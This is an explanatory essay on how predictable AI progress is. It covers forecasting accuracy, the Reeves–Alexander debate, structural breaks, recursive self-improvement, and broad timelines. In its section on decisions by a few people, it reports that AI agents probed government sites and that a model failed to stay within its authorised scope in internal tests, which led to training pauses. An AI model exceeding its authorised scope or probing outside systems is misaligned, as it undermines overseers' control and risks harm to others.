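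Other forecasts have overestimated progress, including the AI Digest forecasters' predictions for SWE-bench Verified. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the community's median forecast for one date on the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, with half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was 69.6%. So forecast errors are not perfectly correlated across AI benchmarks, but nobody has published an estimate of the correlation.

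Forecasts also have to be made early enough to be informative. In another Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked for the best score by 2025. The displayed community forecast of 95% almost matches the result of 94.8%, but the question stayed open until 1 January 2025. By then forecasters could look up the leading scores, so the match doesn't show how predictable the result was in 2021.

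### Markets and simple models

If the best forecasters are already near the limit of predictability, their accuracy is a good estimate of it. One way to find out if they are is to check whether much better-informed forecasts are much more accurate than simple ones. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction and betting markets with simple statistical models on thousands of American football and baseball games and 97 films.

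For football, the simple model used only home advantage and each team's winning percentage over its last 16 games. It started with the 58% of games that home teams win and added half the difference between the two teams' percentages. The markets' predictions of the final points difference were typically off by 13.3 points, and the simple model's error was 0.4 points, or 3%, larger. For baseball, the two methods had the same error in predicting the winner, to two decimal places.

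The simple model for films predicted opening-weekend revenue from the number of screens and the number of web searches in the preceding week. Its typical error was 0.69 on a logarithmic scale, 6% larger than the market's 0.65. Goel and colleagues concluded that two or three facts provide nearly all the predictive power in these domains, and suggested that prediction more generally may have severe limits.

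The gap between forecasting methods can be small whether or not the outcome is predictable. Goel and colleagues also report the errors of a rule that always predicts the average, which we can use to calculate a rough R-squared, the share of variance each method explained. In football, the market explained about 16% of the variance in points differences and the simple model about 11%. For films, the figures were 88% and 87%. The gap was small in both cases, even though film outcomes were mostly predictable with this information and football outcomes mostly weren't. Films were an easy test because the forecasts came just before release, when cinemas had already chosen what to show.

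Daniel Reeves, a co-author of the study, applied its lesson to AI forecasters in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a July 2026 post in his newsletter AGI Friday. He argues that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather, so AI systems will become only slightly better at forecasting than the best people, even if they far surpass people at most other tasks. He limits this claim to the next couple of years and allows that an actual superintelligence might be different.

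### How much room might remain

Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best humans. His main objection to the sports evidence is that leagues deliberately make games hard to predict. They use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a sport whose winner was obvious.

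Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection. They repeated the football comparison using only games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The simple model's error was 13.5 points and the two markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2, so the gap remained small. Alexander is unconvinced, because geopolitical questions seem much more predictable than football. On Metaculus, professional forecasters' Brier scores are 0.13 better than always answering 50% would give, while the football markets' scores were only about 0.04 better.

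This comparison shows that a limit from football doesn't apply to world events, but it doesn't show that forecasts could be more accurate than the professionals'. Some geopolitical questions are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Anyone can beat a 50% forecast on those, so a set with many easy questions will produce a large improvement over 50% forecasts even if nobody can predict the hard ones.

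To estimate the remaining room, Alexander uses three analogies, which he calls anchors. Each takes an advance that has already happened and supposes that the best possible AI would improve on today's top forecasters by a similar amount:

- the gain from simple models to prediction markets in the 2010 study
- the gain from ordinary professional superforecasters to Samotsvety, a team with an unusually good record
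- the lead of chess programs over top players, which he rounds to three pawns and treats as three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster

He converts each gain into a score on Metaculus's scale, then into an average probability for events that a market priced at 50% and that happened. These probabilities are 54%, 56% and 62%.

An average of 54% sounds barely better than the market, but it allows for quite large moves. If the AI is calibrated and its forecasts have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of v, its average probability for the events that happen is

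(0.25 + v) / 0.5 = 0.5 + 2v

An average of 54% therefore implies a v of 0.02. For example, the AI might give half of the events a 64% chance and the other half a 36% chance, moving 14 points from the market each time. Some of these moves would be in the wrong direction, which brings the average down to 54%. An event with even odds has a variance of 0.25, so the AI would have removed 8% of that variance.

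| Anchor | Average probability for events that happen | Typical move from 50% | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models to markets | 54% | 14 points | 8% |
| Superforecasters to Samotsvety | 56% | 17 points | 12% |
| Humans to computers in chess | 62% | 24 points | 24% |

Even with the most generous anchor, 76% of the variance on such questions remains. The anchors describe past improvements in other fields rather than a limit, so this remainder is not necessarily irreducible error. Alexander warns that the conversions are rough and that the true gain could be totally different. He guessed some of the reference scores, relied on AI for part of the arithmetic, and used a scale already distorted by a logarithmic transformation.

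### What the dispute means for AI questions

Reeves's argument fits periods when AI progresses steadily. Extending the recent trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index worked so well from August 2025 that a better forecaster could have improved on it very little, but the same method failed badly from April 2024. If anyone could have foreseen reasoning models from public evidence, they could have done much better than the trend in that earlier period, when a better forecast would have been most useful.

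The 2022 tournament also suggests that superforecasters were not at the limit on AI. The experts gave higher probabilities to all four outcomes, and both groups could read the same published research. This is only modest evidence because the outcomes share a cause. Metaculus forecasters may have had more trouble with AI than with other subjects. In data that Alexander cites, their advantage over a simple formula based on past frequencies was 0.88 on 56 AI questions and 1.25 on all 1,373 questions. He points out that the forecasters may have known less about AI, or that the AI questions may have been harder. Only harder questions would suggest that the limit on forecasting accuracy is lower for AI.

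In his reply to Reeves, Alexander suggests that some questions about AI, such as whether it will take most human jobs by 2050, have almost no irreducible uncertainty. He thinks a genius who fully understood AI and economics could work out nearly everything that matters. The question's broad wording helps his case, because the answer doesn't depend on exactly when any particular job disappears. But the simulated Twitter cascades showed that someone can understand how a system works without knowing what will happen in it. Employment in 2050 will also depend on wars, elections and laws that we may not be able to predict from today's evidence.

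AI forecasters could soon provide better evidence about how far it is possible to outperform human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. *AI forecasting in 2026* reported that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems on Metaculus.

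If AI systems clearly overtake teams of superforecasters on questions about AI, the lower bound on predictability will rise. If their accuracy levels off at that of the superforecasters, Reeves's view will look more plausible, but both may have stopped there because they rely on the same published evidence and make the same mistakes with it.

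## When estimates of the limit fail

Every estimate of how predictable AI progress can be comes from past forecasts and data, so it can be wrong about later years if a new method changes the pace of research, AI speeds up its own development, a few people decide to stop, or forecasters gain or lose access to evidence.

### Structural breaks

A structural break is a change in the process behind a trend, after which the trend's past behaviour no longer describes its future. The arrival of reasoning models was probably one. Around that time, the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising nearly twice as fast. Forecast errors from a period without a break understate future errors, so a limit on predictability estimated from them is too high.

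An invented index shows by how much. Its yearly gains vary by chance around a known average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each year there is also a 10% chance of a break that raises or lowers the average gain by 7 points from then on, which is about the size of the 2024 change. Five years will pass without a break 59% of the time, and an analyst who has seen only such a period will expect a five-year forecast to miss by about 11 points. But the possibility of breaks adds a variance of

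0.1 × 7² × (5² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 1²) = 270

because a break in the first year changes all five gains, a break in the second year changes four, and so on. Chance adds another 125, so the typical error is really about 20 points. For a one-year forecast, breaks raise the typical error only from 5 points to 5.5, so accurate short forecasts say little about the danger to long ones.

After a break, forecasts based on the old trend keep missing in the same direction, and by more at longer lead times. Conversely, an analyst whose data include a break will set the limit on predictability too low if the following years are calm.

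The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to think that nobody can foresee the discoveries behind such breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out his argument, which has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific predictor can predict its own future results, so no society can scientifically predict what it will know in the future.
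3. Therefore nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history.

For example, anyone who could have explained in 2020 exactly how to train a reasoning model would already have invented it.

Popper also distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which depend on conditions that may change. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and Popper thought that human society is neither.

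The growth of effective compute illustrates the point about trends. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. Together they multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. If investment stopped rising and the other two factors stayed the same, effective compute after five years would be about a hundredth of what the trend implies.

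The usual reply to Popper is that total progress can be regular even when individual discoveries are not. A forecaster can predict next year's best score without knowing next year's training methods. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match a leading image-recognition system from 2012 has fallen by about a factor of three each year, and they attribute such gains largely to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs.

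Progress is smoother when it comes from many small improvements than from a few large ones, because the timing of small improvements averages out. If equally important improvements arrive independently at an average of 100 a year, the yearly number has a standard deviation of 10, or 10% of the average. If progress instead depends on an average of four large improvements a year, the standard deviation is 2, or 50% of the average.

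This reply works as long as no single discovery matters very much. Popper accepted that trends exist and that observing them can be useful, so next year's benchmark scores could still be predictable even if his argument is right. But his argument does show why nobody can rule out a break in a trend by studying it more closely, since the record contains no information about methods that researchers haven't invented yet.

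### AI that speeds up AI research

Feedback can make small errors much larger. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes a time d, the total time for all the doublings is

d + dr + dr² + … = d / (1 − r)

When r is 0.8, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 5d. When r is 0.9, it takes 10d.

| r | First 3 doublings | First 10 doublings | All doublings |
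|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4d | 4.5d | 5d |
| 0.9 | 2.7d | 6.5d | 10d |
| 0.95 | 2.9d | 8.0d | 20d |
| 1 | 3d | 10d | no limit |

If the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before, the process ends after 20 months when r is 0.8 and after 40 months when it is 0.9. Yet the first three doublings take about 10 months in one case and 11 in the other, so forecasters would struggle to tell the two cases apart. The second doubling is longer when r is 0.9 than when it is 0.8, but only by 10% of the first doubling's length. METR's repeated tests implied an error of about a quarter of a doubling per measurement, so the measured length of a single doubling would typically be off by about 35%.

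Real growth can't continue to infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow it long before then, but say that nobody knows when this would happen for automated AI research. Until growth slowed, a limit on predictability estimated from years of steady growth would be too high. Each doubling would take less time than the last, and forecasters who agreed about the past would give very different dates for the same milestone.

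Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether this feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three terms is greater than 1:

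- the return to research, which is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capabilities
- the elasticity of AI capabilities with respect to algorithmic efficiency

They set the first term to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, measuring capability as the exponential of the Epoch index. The second term must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

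The available evidence suggests a productivity gain of about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln(4)/16 = 0.087 per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, especially since they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the feedback is getting stronger.

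Other published figures for the same quantities give very different results. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. Using it would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. But technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would reduce the 9% to between 2% and 4%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

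Some evidence that the feedback is strengthening comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from the company's *When AI builds itself*.

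An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose two steps of training each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them need almost none. Training then becomes at most twice as efficient, and progress slows again unless AI can improve the other step too. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples. Forecasters who assumed the acceleration would continue would predict too much progress, and an analyst who used their errors to estimate the limit of predictability could set it too low for the calmer years that followed.

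The acceleration might also be confined to tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Benchmark scores could then become much less predictable while economic growth remained about as predictable as before.

### Decisions by a few people

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety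 tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

A forecaster who knew exactly how computing power turns into capability could still have missed these events, because they depended on a few managers' decisions. A forecast also has to specify which outcome it predicts. Because the release was shelved, someone could have predicted GPT-6.1 Astra's abilities correctly and still been wrong about the best publicly available model in October.

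People outside AI companies make such decisions too. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

If an analyst estimates the limit on predictability from years without decisions that interrupt progress, the estimate will be too high for years with such decisions. The sign of this error would be a gap between forecast and outcome that opens on the date of a decision. But decisions can also make progress more predictable. For example, if governments enforced a fixed yearly cap on training compute, an estimate based on the present race between companies might be too low.

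Forecasters can avoid some of this uncertainty by making forecasts that are conditional on a policy. Imagine that three independent things determine an index's value at the end of next year:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Conditions that public evidence reveals | 20 |
| Whether the leading company pauses | 21 |
| Chance | 16 |

The company has a 30% chance of pausing, and a pause would lower the index by 10 points, so the decision adds 0.3 × 0.7 × 10² = 21 to the variance. If public evidence gives no clue to the decision, an unconditional forecast can explain at most 20 out of 57, or 35% of the variance. If the forecast assumes no pause, only the other two sources of variance remain, and it can explain at most 20 out of 36, or 56%. Its typical error is then 4 points instead of 6.

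Popper thought that most scientific predictions are conditional. Conditional forecasts are also more useful to governments than unconditional ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance, and recommends asking how forecasts differ under different policies.

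Researchers can check a conditional forecast about a policy only if somebody adopts that policy. It is also hard to separate a policy's effect from the reasons for adopting it. A company may pause because its new model is unexpectedly capable, and the pause is then evidence of fast progress as well as a cause of slower progress. To learn what the pause itself would do, researchers have to specify in the survey a reason for it that is unrelated to the model's abilities, such as a court order.

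### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can change what it predicts. Investors who believe a forecast of rapid progress may pay for the chips that make it come true. A government that believes a forecast of an AI-assisted cyberattack may strengthen its defences and prevent the attack. Yan and Rahal hope that accurate predictions in social policy could similarly help people avoid bad outcomes.

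In some cases no published forecast can be accurate. Suppose an accident will happen unless a regulator bans a technology, and the regulator will ban it only if the official forecast puts the probability of an accident above 50%. If the forecast is 50% or less, the accident happens. If it is higher, the ban prevents the accident. The official forecaster therefore can't get a better Brier score than 0.25, the score anyone gets by always answering 50%. A colleague who saw the official forecast and kept her own private could score a perfect 0.

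A poor forecasting record can make the limit on predictability look too low if the forecasts helped people prevent what they predicted. Forecasts that help bring about what they predict can make it look too high, because their accuracy partly reflects their influence. With a large set of minor questions, researchers could publish a random half of the forecasts, seal the rest, and compare the accuracy of the two halves. They can't do this for AI progress as a whole, because the published and sealed forecasts would share the same outcome.

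### What insiders know

The limit depends on what a forecaster knows, so an estimate based on public information is too low for company insiders. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an OpenAI chart of how much its median researcher spent on AI each day. The figure was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. He guessed that the steep rise in late July began when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

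If he is right, OpenAI's staff had been using the model for about a month before its release on 3 September. In August they could have predicted the next record on many benchmarks largely by looking at results they already had. Their advantage would be much smaller for forecasts about 2030, because results in 2030 will depend on models nobody has trained yet.

When an estimate fails in this way, someone forecasts more accurately than the supposed limit allows, by more than luck could explain. This can also happen after tests improve.

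Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish to help outsiders forecast AI progress. The main gaps are in data on how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending between staff, data and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders have almost no data on how much companies spend on running AI systems for research. Some of the suggestions would take little effort, such as asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

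*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research AI does, but may be reluctant to share the results for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulation. It suggests common standards for measurement, and warns that outsiders' guesses from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

An estimate of the limit can also become outdated when less information is public. Cunningham and colleagues note that data on the computing power used to train models have been scarce since 2024. A limit estimated from earlier years, when outsiders knew more about how developers trained their models, may therefore overstate how well outsiders can predict progress today.

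### Broad timelines and close tracking

Estimates can fail in many ways, so one response is to plan for a very wide range of dates. The philosopher Toby Ord argues for this in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), which is about when transformative AI will arrive. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

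Ord gives two main reasons for such a wide range. First, well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Second, many of these people are very uncertain themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050, and he sees only a 27% chance of such AI by 2028, the year he considers most likely.

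Ord concludes that people should prepare for transformative AI to arrive early without abandoning slow projects. He gives it about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to be resolved, because he thinks it probably won't be until the events are happening.

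However, people who follow the trends closely can narrow the range. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether the task horizon doubles every four months or every eight. After a year it will have doubled either three times or one and a half times, a difference about four times the error in measuring that growth. She can therefore tell within a year which rate is right, provided that METR has tasks long enough to measure the best models. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that tracking how much of AI research is automated could greatly improve forecasts with little effort.

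She would still need to know how capable AI must be to transform the world. If the necessary task horizon could be anything from a month of work to a century, that uncertainty spans about ten doublings. Her range of dates would then be about three and a half years wide if each doubling takes four months, and about seven years wide if each takes eight. Both ranges are far narrower than Ord's, but they depend on the pace staying the same. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely breaks, feedback and deliberate pauses are, and a steady trend provides little evidence about any of these.

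Past forecasts support Ord's view. Over five years, the expected wait for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5, so a forecaster who gave a narrow range at the start would probably have been badly wrong.

A wide range of possible dates leaves open how people should plan. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines*, agrees that the range should be wide but thinks most people should concentrate on early dates. He puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He argues that work aimed at the near future is easier to plan because less will have changed by then, that an early arrival would be more dangerous, and that most of this work would remain useful if AI took longer.
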